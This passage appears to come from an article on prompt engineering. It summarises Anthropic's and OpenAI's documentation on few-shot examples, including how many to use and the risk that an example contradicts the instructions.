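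Anthropic's earlier advice was simpler. An older guide recommended three to five examples and said that more examples meant better performance. The documentation for an earlier reasoning mode said that Claude would follow the reasoning patterns in examples but might do better if left to reason in its own way.

OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, from the GPT-5.5 period, presents examples as a way to steer a model towards a new task without fine-tuning. Its sample prompt contains labeled product reviews without reasoning. In its older guide for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI suggested adding a few examples if the output had complex requirements and a prompt without examples fell short. It warned that results may be poor if the examples don't match the instructions closely. For instance, if the instructions specify prices in whole dollars but an example includes cents, the model could follow either one.
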